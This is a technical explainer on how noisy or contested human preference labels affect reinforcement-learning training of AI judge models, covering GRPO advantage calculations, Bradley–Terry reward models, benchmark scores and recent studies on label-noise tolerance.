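# Filtering Contested Human Preference Pairs Before Training AI Judges by Reinforcement Learning

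## How human preference labels become rewards for a judge

An AI judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two candidate responses, compares them in writing and then names the better one. Developers use judges to grade the output of other language models and to supply the reward when they train those models further. They usually train the judge itself by reinforcement learning on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response people preferred, and the judge receives a reward each time its verdict matches the label.

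People often disagree about which response is better, but even a contested pair gets a single label, which is sometimes wrong. Developers have tried dropping contested pairs, relabeling them with stronger models, and keeping them with a softer reward. Whether any of these methods produces a better judge depends on how a label becomes a reward and why people disagree.

### Scalar reward models and judges

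A reward model, in the broad sense, rates responses so that a developer can train another model towards the higher-rated ones. The older type, the scalar reward model, gives each response a single number and writes nothing. Its training usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, training minimises the loss

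$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With equal scores, the labelled winner has a probability of one half and the loss is about 0.69. If the winner leads by two points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Researchers also use the gap itself, the score margin, as a sign of how firmly a model sides with a label.

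A judge, or generative reward model, keeps the ability to write text. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a family of judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Those that started from ordinary instruction-following models follow a fixed procedure, which begins by classifying the prompt as chat or reasoning. For a reasoning prompt, such as a mathematics problem, the judge solves the problem itself and checks both responses against its solution. For a chat prompt, it writes a rubric with weighted criteria and compares the responses on each. In both cases, it ends with its verdict, A or B.

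In one example from Chen and colleagues, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The first response lists eleven symptoms without explanation, and the second lists seven and explains them. RM-R1 gave accuracy the largest weight, marked the first response down for supposedly untypical items such as vision loss, and chose the second, which Chen and colleagues count as the correct verdict. But eye damage is a recognised complication of the disease, so the judge reached that verdict partly for a doubtful reason.

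In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimate that a model that writes a critique before scoring uses more than 100 times as much compute per judgment as a scalar model, which needs only the equivalent of one generated token. They trained both types on their data, and the best critique-writing models beat the best scalar models by one to two percentage points on two benchmarks. This is weak evidence for the value of written reasoning, because the two types started from different base models.

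### One training step

Chen and colleagues first fine-tune their instruction-following models on about 8,700 worked judgments from stronger models, though some of these judgments needed repair. They then run reinforcement learning on about 64,000 preference pairs, whose labels become rewards.

The judge receives the prompt and both responses, but not the label. It samples seven rollouts, each a complete judgment with its own reasoning and verdict. Because sampling is random, their verdicts can differ. A simple rule extracts the verdict letter from each rollout and compares it with the label. A match earns +1 and anything else earns −1. This verdict reward depends only on the final choice, and Chen and colleagues give no separate reward for the reasoning. They also tried a reward for correct formatting and saw no significant difference.

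An algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then turns the rewards into advantages. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $G$ is the number of rollouts, seven in this case. Suppose five of the seven verdicts match the label. The mean reward is 3/7, or about 0.43, and the standard deviation is about 0.90. Each matching rollout then gets an advantage of about +0.63, and each of the other two gets about −1.58. The rarer outcome always gets the advantage with the larger magnitude. If all seven verdicts agree, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair in that step. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change the advantages,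 so a reward of 1 or 0, which *R-Align* (2026) describes as the standard baseline, gives the same advantages as +1 or −1.

The update raises the probability of tokens (words or pieces of words) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative advantage. To limit the change, GRPO clips the update once a token's probability has moved too far from its old value (20% in RM-R1), and a small penalty keeps the judge close to the model it was before reinforcement learning.

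Every token in a rollout shares the same advantage. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *RM-OPD* that training therefore reinforces or discourages the sound and unsound steps of a critique equally. They also note that two critiques of very different quality earn the same reward if they reach the same verdict. *Judging the Justification* (2026) similarly notes that two judges equally likely to name the labelled winner can receive equal reward however differently they reason.

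Some newer methods also evaluate the judge's reasoning. *R-Align* gives a reward only if the verdict matches the human label and a second model approves the written judgment. Su and colleagues use specialist judges in mathematics, code and safety to grade a student judge's text token by token. Both methods still depend on the labels, because *R-Align* requires a matching verdict and Su and colleagues trained their specialists with GRPO on verdict correctness. They describe reinforcement learning on mixed preference data, with a reward based only on the verdict, as the mainstream way to train general-purpose judges as of October 2026.

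### From several votes to one label

Some labels in such training don't come from human votes. RM-R1's training set of about 72,000 pairs includes 8,000 code pairs whose makers had a model insert bugs into programs, so the label follows from how they built the pair. About a tenth of the set comes from HelpSteer2, whose labels are based on human annotation.

HelpSteer3-Preference, a later and larger collection from the same line of work, shows how human labelling usually works. It has about 40,000 pairs, each judged independently by three to five people. They chose among six grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The absolute value of the grade is the preference strength. Wang, Zeng and colleagues then kept the three votes that agreed most, averaged them and rounded to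 a whole number. A pair with a final score of zero is a tie.

Converting votes into rewards discards information about how much annotators disagreed and how strongly they felt. Suppose five annotators vote +2, +2, +2, −2 and −3. The first three agree most, so the pair enters the dataset as a win for the second response, with no record that two annotators firmly preferred the first. A verdict reward then discards the strength of the preference, because it uses only the letter of the preferred response. A unanimous "much better" and a three-to-two split over "slightly better" therefore produce the same reward.

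Splits of this kind are common in datasets that preserve individual votes. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined two such datasets in *Diffusion Reward Models*. In HelpSteer2, where ratings run from 0 to 4, annotators differed by at least two points on the helpfulness of 43% of responses. In MultiPref, which records several comparisons of the same two responses, 46% of pairs had votes on opposite sides. The ratings often fell into separate clusters, which small errors around a shared opinion would not be expected to produce. However, the level of disagreement depends heavily on what annotators are asked to judge. On harmlessness, 87% of the MultiPref examples had fully consistent votes.

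Published agreement can still be high. HelpSteer3-Preference has an agreement score (weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) of 0.89. Wang, Zeng and colleagues calculated it after removing outlying votes and pairs with wide disagreement, and they attribute the high score partly to those removals.

### Slips, close calls and differences in taste

A pair is contested when annotators, or the models that check their work, disagree about which response is better. The cause may be a mistake, such as when an annotator overlooks a factual error or trusts code that does not run, and would reverse the vote on careful review. If such votes decide the label, the label is wrong.

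In other pairs, the two responses are so close in quality that the vote is nearly random. Review would not overturn the label, but the label carries little information. When annotators instead differ in taste, for example because some want a detailed answer and others a brief one, the label records whose preference prevailed.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that raters' disagreements reflect differences in taste, not only carelessness. The study collected overall verdicts and, separately, comparisons on single attributes such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. Seven human raters compared 21 pairs of responses, chosen because language models had disagreed on them. Any two raters agreed on the attributes 92.8% of the time, but on the overall winner only 57.6% of the time. This small, selected sample cannot show how common such cases are, but the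 same pattern appeared among language-model judges on thousands of pairs. On one pair, about a home workout, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which response was better, yet all 19 found the same response more specific.

When two model judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64% of the time, compared with 92% for harmfulness. Some of the disagreement about accuracy must be error, since factual questions have right answers. Cao and colleagues caution that disagreement alone does not establish subjectivity.

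The votes seldom show why annotators disagreed. Mild votes on both sides suggest a close call, while strong votes on both sides make that unlikely but could come from either a mistake or a difference in taste. Wang, Zeng and colleagues give both explanations for the pairs they exclude, saying that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. A filter based on vote counts will therefore tend to remove honest disagreements along with wrong labels.

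### Three benchmarks and where scores stand

Researchers usually measure both types of reward model by how often they pick the labelled winner on a fixed test set. *RewardBench* has about 3,000 prompts across chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected response that differ in subtle but checkable ways, such as a bug or a false statement. RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, and varies the length and formatting of the responses to test whether a model prefers style to substance. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the rejected chat responses in RM-Bench are good answers with factual errors inserted. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect responses to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

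All three contain mostly questions with checkable answers, so they can measure whether a filter made a judge better at catching errors. They are much less informative about pairs on which people differ in taste.

A scalar model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) scores highest on the first two, while judges score highest on JudgeBench. *Skill-RM* (2026), which equips a judge with written evaluation procedures and tools, ranks a rival system, OpenRS, first in its comparison, though with a customised set-up.

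| System | Type | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | scalar | 97.8 | 96.0 | 83.4 | Liu and colleagues |
| Skill-RM, 27B | judge | – | 91.5 | 82.1 | *Skill-RM* |
| OpenRS, 27B | judge | – | 87.5 | 93.1 | *Skill-RM* |
| RM-R1, 32B | judge | 90.9 | 83.9 | 56.1 | Chen and colleagues; JudgeBench from *Skill-RM* |

None of these systems builds on the strongest proprietary models of late 2026, which would probably score higher. But RewardBench has little room left for higher scores. Liu and colleagues found that gains above about 80% do not reliably carry over to other benchmarks, and models score about 20 points lower on its successor, *RewardBench 2*.

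Small score gaps between papers deserve little weight. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) independently tested an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model and obtained 76.4% on JudgeBench, while Liu and colleagues report 80.0% and 83.4% for their two Llama-based models of that size. Capping output at 4,096 tokens also lowered the JudgeBench score of the judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) from 88.3% to 83.7%, because some judgments reached the limit before giving a verdict. Comparisons within one paper, with the same base model and test settings, are safer. For example, Chen and colleagues raised a 32-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score from 85.8% to 89.5% through reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for the verdict and the format.

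## What a wrong label does under a right-or-wrong reward

Suppose a judge compares responses A and B, and A is better, but the annotators overlooked an error in B and labeled it the better response. Of the judge's eight rollouts, six choose A and two choose B. The verdict reward is 1 for each rollout that chose B and 0 for the other six. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each wrong judgment gets an advantage of +1.73 and each right one gets −0.58. The update makes the two wrong judgments and their reasoning more likely, and the six right ones less likely.

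A correct label would have produced the same numbers with the signs reversed:

| Label | Each of the six rollouts choosing A | Each of the two rollouts choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| B (wrong) | −0.58 | +1.73 |

GRPO cannot distinguish these two cases because the reward depends only on whether a verdict matches the label. A wrong label therefore counts exactly as much as a right one.

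The size of the push depends on how the verdicts split. If a share $m$ of the group matches the label, the advantages reduce to a simple form, which *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives for any reward of 1 or 0:

$$A_{\text{match}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-m}{m}}, \qquad A_{\text{mismatch}} = -\sqrt{\frac{m}{1-m}}$$

When a label is wrong, the rollouts that match it are the mistaken ones, and the formula gives each of them more weight the fewer there are. Each wrong verdict gets +1.00 if four of the eight are wrong, +1.73 if two are, and +2.65 if only one is. A judge that has almost stopped making a particular mistake therefore gets its strongest reinforcement per rollout when it makes that mistake again. But the total positive advantage falls as wrong verdicts become rarer, from 4.00 for an even split to 3.46 for two wrong verdicts and 2.65 for one, so a wrong label does the most damage in a single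 step when the judge is undecided.

Some implementations divide by the sample standard deviation, which *SPPO* (2026) writes out with its extra factor of $N/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the group size. This changes the advantages in the example to +1.62 and −0.54. Others skip the division. By the calculation in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this shrinks advantages nearly threefold when one rollout in eight succeeds, so the lone wrong verdict would get +0.88 instead of +2.65. A wrong label still reverses the signs of the advantages in every version.

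### The average over many pairs

A training set contains many pairs, and most of their labels are right. Let $e$ be the share of wrong labels, and assume for now that errors strike pairs at random, whatever the pair contains. Take any rollout and let $A$ be the advantage it would get under the correct label. With probability $1-e$ it gets $A$, and with probability $e$ it gets $-A$. On average it gets

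$$(1-e)\,A + e\,(-A) = (1-2e)\,A$$

The useful signal thus shrinks to $1-2e$ of its original size. With 10% wrong labels, 80% of the signal remains. With 25% wrong, 50% remains, with 40% wrong, 20% remains, and with 50% wrong, none remains. Above 50%, the average update favours the worse response.

The same factor appears if one asks what GRPO is maximising. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that in an idealised setting with very large groups, GRPO climbs the function $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a rewarded answer. For a judge with a correct label, $p$ is the probability of choosing the better response. A wrong label replaces $p$ with $1-p$, and since

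$$2\arcsin\sqrt{1-p} = \pi - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

the slope is the exact opposite at every value of $p$. Mixing right and wrong labels leaves the original objective multiplied by $1-2e$, plus a constant that has no effect on training.

This calculation leaves out two parts of the full algorithm. Clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently once token probabilities have moved, so the factor is exact only at the start of each round of updates. The penalty that keeps the judge close to its starting model does not depend on the labels, so wrong labels weaken the signal relative to the penalty, by half when a quarter of the labels are wrong.

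The value of $e$ depends on the dataset and on what counts as an error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) examines three public preference datasets and classes 1.4% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF as noisy, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. Purely random errors at those rates would leave 97%, 22% and 4% of the signal. The two higher rates probably include many close calls and differences in taste as well as wrong labels.

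### Rate or fate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a more general version of this result. They study GRPO with a checker that makes two kinds of mistake. It rewards a share $\delta_{\text{FP}}$ of bad answers (false positives) and denies the reward to a share $\delta_{\text{FN}}$ of good ones (false negatives). The average gap in advantage between good and bad answers is then $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and

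$$J = 1 - \delta_{\text{FP}} - \delta_{\text{FN}}$$

A wrong preference label causes both mistakes, because it rewards every wrong verdict on the pair and rejects every right one. Both error rates therefore equal $e$, and $J$ becomes $1-2e$.

From this gap, Rad and colleagues derive how the probability $u$ of a bad answer changes during training. In the simplest case, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad, and $\eta$ as the learning rate,

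$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,u^2(1-u)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone determines the direction of learning. Bad answers disappear if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative, while at zero the model drifts. When $J$ is positive, noise changes the rate of learning but not the outcome. At $J = 0.5$, for example, training needs roughly twice as many steps to make the same progress. The experiments on Python problems fit the predicted reversal, although the runs were too short to show whether noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy.

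The theory holds only if the model sometimes produces a good answer, since GRPO cannot reinforce answers the model never samples, and if no penalty ties the model to its starting point. Rad and colleagues find that with such a penalty, training settles at a point where reward and penalty balance. That point depends on $J$, so noise affects the final accuracy as well as the speed of training. RM-R1's training includes such a penalty.

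Their noise also differs from label noise in preference data because they flip the reward of each rollout independently, so eight identical verdicts can still receive a mixture of ones and zeros. A wrong preference label flips the whole group together, and a unanimous group produces no update whether the label is right or wrong. Independent flips are harder in this respect because they keep $\sigma$ above zero even for a nearly perfect model. With false negatives, the remaining error falls only in proportion to $1/t$ late in training, instead of $1/t^2$ with clean rewards. Errors that flip whole groups avoid that extra slowdown, but they never change, which is worse once training returns to the same pairs.

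### Why the best policy survives, and when it does not

If a judge picks the better response with probability $p$, its expected reward on a pair with random label errors is

$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

For any $e$ below one half, this rises with $p$. The judge that always picks the better response therefore still gets the highest reward, as it would with clean labels, but that reward is lower because the judge matches only about 80% of the labels when 20% are wrong. This is the theoretical argument for not filtering noisy labels, and it depends on an assumption about where the errors fall.

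Real labelling errors have patterns. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, which deals with scalar reward models, describes preference noise as dependent on the individual pair and warns that reward models memorise erroneous patterns. Suppose that in a third of pairs the worse response is longer, and that hurried annotators choose it 60% of the time but make no mistakes in the other pairs. Only 20% of all labels are wrong, yet within that third the factor $1-2e$ is −0.2, so training pushes the judge towards the longer, worse response. A judge that always picks the better response matches 80% of the labels, while one that switches to the longer response in the affected third matches 87%. The error rate must therefore stay below one half within every group of pairs that the judge can learn to recognise, not just overall.

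A rising training reward does not rule out wrong labels. A mathematics model trained entirely on wrong answers earned a 149% higher average reward than on clean data. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that the wrong answers matched mistakes the model was already prone to make.

Even random label errors are a problem when data are limited. The factor $1-2e$ describes the average update, but each wrong label still produces a full-sized update in the wrong direction, so noise weakens the signal without reducing the scatter around it. To estimate the right direction as well as with clean labels, a developer needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs, or about 2.8 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%. The problem is worst for rare distinctions. If only five pairs in the training set teach a judge to spot a certain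 kind of flaw, and each label has a 30% chance of being wrong, there is a 16% chance that most of the five labels are wrong.

Training for several epochs does not correct wrong labels, because each preference label stays the same every time the judge sees the pair. Errors would average out over many visits to the same prompt if a checker made them afresh each time. With fixed labels, a judge large enough to recognise individual pairs can get more reward by also learning the wrong labels. If a random share $e$ of the labels is wrong, a judge that is always right matches a share $1-e$ of them, so training accuracy well above $1-e$ is a rough sign that the judge has begun to memorise mistakes.

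### Why few wrong labels are harmless to a judge

Much of the research on noisy rewards comes from mathematics, where a wrong label often has no effect. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides wrong labels into two types. An inactive label is a wrong answer that the model never produces. If the labelled answer is 517 and no rollout arrives at 517, every rollout earns zero and the problem only wastes computation. An active label is one the model sometimes produces, so GRPO rewards those rollouts and trains the model towards the error.

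To compare inactive and active noise, Yang, Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong labels. For inactive noise, they replaced the right answers with strings the model was unlikely to write, and for active noise, with wrong answers it had just generated. The untrained model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks. Training with 10% wrong labels raised this to 44.5% under inactive noise but only 38.2% under active noise. With 50% wrong labels, the scores were almost equal, at 36.1% and 35.5%. With 90%, the model still reached 36.2% under inactive noise but fell to 21.7% under active noise, below its untrained score.

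A judge has only two possible verdicts, so a wrong label is always the incorrect verdict, and a judge that reaches different conclusions on different attempts will eventually choose it. Formally, a wrong label is active if the model has any probability above zero of giving that wrong answer, so nearly every wrong preference label is active. Results from mathematics that rely on inactive noise therefore make label errors look safer than they would be for a judge.

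How often a wrong label affects training depends on the judge's confidence, because a group of rollouts that all reach the same verdict provides no training signal. If each rollout has a 25% chance of a wrong verdict, a group of eight contains both verdicts 90% of the time. At a 5% chance, this falls to 34%, and at 1% to 8%. A wrong label on an easy pair therefore usually has no effect, but one on a pair that divides the judge's rollouts affects training almost every time the pair is used. Annotators often disagree on those pairs too.

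Small groups also limit the damage from a rare mistake. By the formula above, a verdict with a true probability of 1% would have an advantage of about +10, but if it appears in a group of eight, it makes up at least one eighth of the sample, which caps its advantage at +2.65. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that this kind of underestimate is unavoidable whenever the true probability is below one over the group size. They regard it as a defect because it slows learning from rare correct answers, but it is useful when the label is wrong. Sampling 64 rollouts instead of eight would raise the cap to +7.9 and the chance of sampling the 1% verdict at least once from 8% to 47%.

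Wrong labels also compete with the right labels around them. In the mathematics experiments with half the labels wrong, accuracy on mislabelled problems at first rose almost as fast as on clean ones, and fell behind only later. Yang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the early gains to shared parameters: what the model learns from a clean problem also helps it with a mislabelled one. (They use this window to replace suspect labels with the model's own majority answer.) Their theory gives a critical share of active wrong labels, above which the errors win:

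$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma\, G_c}{\gamma\, G_c + G_n}$$

Here $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the typical sizes of the advantages on clean and mislabelled problems, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly learning carries over from one to the other. If a judge's verdicts split similarly on both, $G_c$ and $G_n$ are equal, because a wrong label changes only the sign of the advantages. The threshold then simplifies to $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, which is 50% for perfect transfer ($\gamma = 1$) and 33% for half-strength transfer ($\gamma = 0.5$). The formula treats $\gamma$ as a constant, though it would vary in any real training run. It still explains why a judge could start to learn wrong labels well before half of the labels are wrong. When a mislabelled pair resembles few others, training on the rest of the dataset does little to counteract its wrong label.

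### The same label in a scalar reward model

A scalar reward model reacts to a wrong label differently, which matters because so much of the evidence on filtering comes from such models. With $\Delta$ as the score margin, the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

The pull on the margin therefore equals the probability that the model gives to the response the label rejects. If a scalar model gives the better response a 75% chance of winning, like the judge in the opening example, a correct label pulls with strength 0.25. A wrong label pulls in the opposite direction with strength 0.75, three times as hard. For GRPO, in the idealised setting of Davis and Recht, the corresponding pull on the log-odds of the judge's verdict has strength $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ whether the label is right or wrong.

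| Probability given to the better response | Bradley–Terry, correct label | Bradley–Terry, wrong label | GRPO, either label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The two methods use different learning rates, so it is more useful to compare the effects of right and wrong labels within each method than across them. When a scalar model is already confident in the correct answer, a correct label barely changes it, while a wrong label produces nearly the largest possible update. A judge that is equally confident rarely samples the wrong verdict, so training rarely reinforces that verdict even when the label is wrong. Removing wrong labels from easy pairs should therefore help a scalar model more than a judge.

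This advantage comes from GRPO's weighting, and not all reinforcement learning methods share it. Another common method samples answers and fine-tunes on those that earn the reward. Davis and Recht show that this comes close to maximising the logarithm of $p$, so a judge trained that way would respond to a wrong label much as the scalar model does.

The two types also converge to different results. With random errors at rate $e$, the Bradley–Terry gradients from correct and wrong labels cancel when the model gives the better response a probability of $1-e$. At 20% noise, the model settles at 80%, or a margin of about 1.4 points, so its ranking stays correct but its confidence shrinks. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar split between accuracy and average margin, which did not fall together in two scalar models trained on HH-RLHF with 0% to 50% of the labels swapped at random.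 The average margin halved at 16% swapped labels in the smaller model and 33% in the larger, and reliance on response length grew as more labels were swapped.

GRPO has no such equilibrium. Without a penalty, the judge moves towards complete certainty whenever most labels are correct. The same happens when annotators split 60–40, if similar pairs keep receiving the majority's label. A scalar model can give a contested pair a small margin, but a judge trained only on the verdict learns to side with the majority every time. This is one reason some researchers prefer softer rewards for such pairs.

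### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Even when the labels are correct, a reward based only on the verdict gives full reward for a right verdict reached by guessing or for a poor reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, attribute this to there being only two possible verdicts. In mathematics, they argue, a correct answer usually implies sound working because so many answers are possible.

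They measured the difference by having Gemini 2.5 Pro compare models' mathematical solutions with reference solutions. It also compared judges' critiques with those human annotators had written for HelpSteer3. In mathematics, models very rarely reached correct answers through invalid reasoning. On preference pairs, flawed critiques accompanied 44% of correct verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques.

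These rates are probably somewhat too high. The test counts a critique as sound when its main points resemble the annotators', so a judge can fail by giving a valid reason the annotators did not mention. The comparison of main points had 92% agreement with hand labels, but this was checked on only 49 critiques. The models are also more than a year old.

Training on verdicts alone can make a judge's reasoning worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, broke the annotators' explanations into separate points and measured how many of them a judge recovered. After GRPO with a verdict reward, the share fell from 25% to 21%, and the proportion of stated reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. A second judge, trained with a reward that also depended on the annotators' reasons, recovered 37% of the points. Its 30-billion-parameter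 version scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% with the verdict reward. Both runs used the same data and labels, so the improvement did not come from correcting labels.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also rewarded critiques that resembled human ones, in a method they call RM-NLHF. Across seven benchmarks their 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4%, compared with 61.6% when they removed the critique reward. (The paper prints 64.8% for the full method, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.)

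Unsound reasoning and wrong labels need different remedies. Dropping contested pairs does not prevent a lucky guess from being rewarded on a pair where every annotator agreed and the label is right. Rewarding good critiques does not correct for a wrong label. RM-NLHF gives no reward when the verdict differs from the label, however good the critique. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the reasoning score by the verdict reward, with the same result. In the opening example, the six rollouts that correctly chose A would get no reward under either scheme, and the two that chose B could get a bonus for repeating the annotators' mistaken explanation.

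## How much label noise reinforcement learning tolerates

In 2025, several papers reported that wrong labels barely harm reinforcement learning. Papers from 2026 disagree about how far this is true. Nearly all the experiments use mathematics or programming, where a program checks each answer, so their error rates may not apply to training a judge.

### The claims of 2025

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose reference answers were supposedly all wrong. The model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose by up to 24 points, according to *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang), which criticises this work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, puts the gain at 29 points with correct answers and 21 with random rewards.

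Lv and colleagues (2025) instead reversed the rewards on a share of the questions. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30% reversed.

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the 21 points must have come from something else. The gain mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a contest newer than the model, and Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 55% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 4%. Another explanation is that the prompt affects the score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are so sensitive to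 prompt format that a missing instruction can shift the baseline substantially. The prompt also matters during training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo 2 model received random rewards on strings of random tokens, and its final accuracy depended sharply on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Researchers still dispute the mechanism, but a higher benchmark score does not prove that a model learned from its labels.

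### Wrong labels that were right

Zhu and Kang re-examined the supposedly all-wrong dataset, which consists of answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself generated. Eight of the first 20 answers they inspected were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the reference gave only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognise a right answer in an unfamiliar format.

To clean the data, they had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and compared the "wrong" labels with the list, first by program and then with GPT-5. In the last round, they checked 100 of GPT-5's decisions by hand and found no errors. The procedure removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

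Zhu and Kang then trained the same model with GRPO, separately on clean labels and on the remaining wrong ones. With the wrong labels, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with clean labels, compared with a gap of about five points in the earlier work. It also scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another contest. The AIME result is based on 60 problems, so ten points is only six problems, while nine points on MATH-500 is 45 problems.

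With one attempt per problem, the model trained on wrong labels still did better than the untrained model. But it did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box, so better mathematics probably explains little of the improvement. With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong labels scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model.

Replacing the answers with random whole numbers was even worse, leaving the model 7 to 28 points below its starting level. The model would rarely produce these numbers, but when one rollout in a group of 16 matches the label by luck, it gets an advantage of +3.9 regardless of its reasoning, which may explain part of the drop.

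The average benchmark score fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong, and the drop grew steadily to 9.8 points when all of them were. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. A 1.5-point difference could easily be chance, but the steady increase is harder to explain that way.

Zhu and Kang also tested five modified versions of GRPO with half the labels wrong. Some discard groups in which every rollout earns the same reward, some change the clipping, and one corrects the update for a known error rate. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean labels. The correction failed even though they supplied the true error rate. It assumes that errors are random, whereas these followed the model's own mistakes. A similar correction did help with random errors in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025).

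### Human mistakes in database queries

Zhu and Kang's second experiment is closer to a judge's situation because its label errors, like those in human preference data, were made by people. It uses BIRD, a dataset in which people wrote database queries to answer questions posed in plain English. The model earns a reward when its query returns the same result as the human-written query.

Zhu and Kang drew 600 training examples at random. One author proposed corrections, another checked them, and together they corrected 372, or 62%. They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and the corrected versions, and tested them on a separate set that had also been corrected. Models trained on the originals scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected versions. Again, adjusting the updates for noise did not consistently improve the results.

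This is good evidence that real annotation errors do damage, even in large models. It is weaker evidence about moderate noise, because 62% of the data was wrong, and few developers would knowingly train on data that bad. It also doesn't show how the damage arises. Some of the wrong queries may have trained the models to make mistakes, while others may only have wasted examples because no rollout matched them.

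### Little loss up to 30%

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached a milder conclusion a month later in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, usually with 2,048 problems. They corrupted a label by replacing it with the most frequent wrong answer among 96 sampled from the model, and kept the replacement throughout training.

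Most of the seven combinations of model and subject scored close to their clean-label results when up to 30% of the labels were corrupted. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science at 70% corruption. Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen on graph puzzles, got worse once corruption reached 50%.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models knew before reinforcement learning. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast at every noise level, which suggests that it was memorising answers, right or wrong. Its reasoning also supported its final answers less often than Qwen's did. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by worked solutions with explicit reasoning. After that, reinforcement learning improved the model even with 70% of the labels corrupted, though training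 on worked solutions alone wasn't enough under noise.

The starting model may matter as much for judges. RM-R1's initial fine-tuning on judgments with written-out reasoning might make a judge less prone to memorise bad labels, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### How each study made its noise

Gupta and Joshi argue that the disagreement mostly disappears once you separate random errors from errors that follow the model's own mistakes. This distinction explains why Lv and colleagues found little damage while Zhu and Kang found a lot. It does not explain the results of Rahman and colleagues, who also used the model's own wrong answers.

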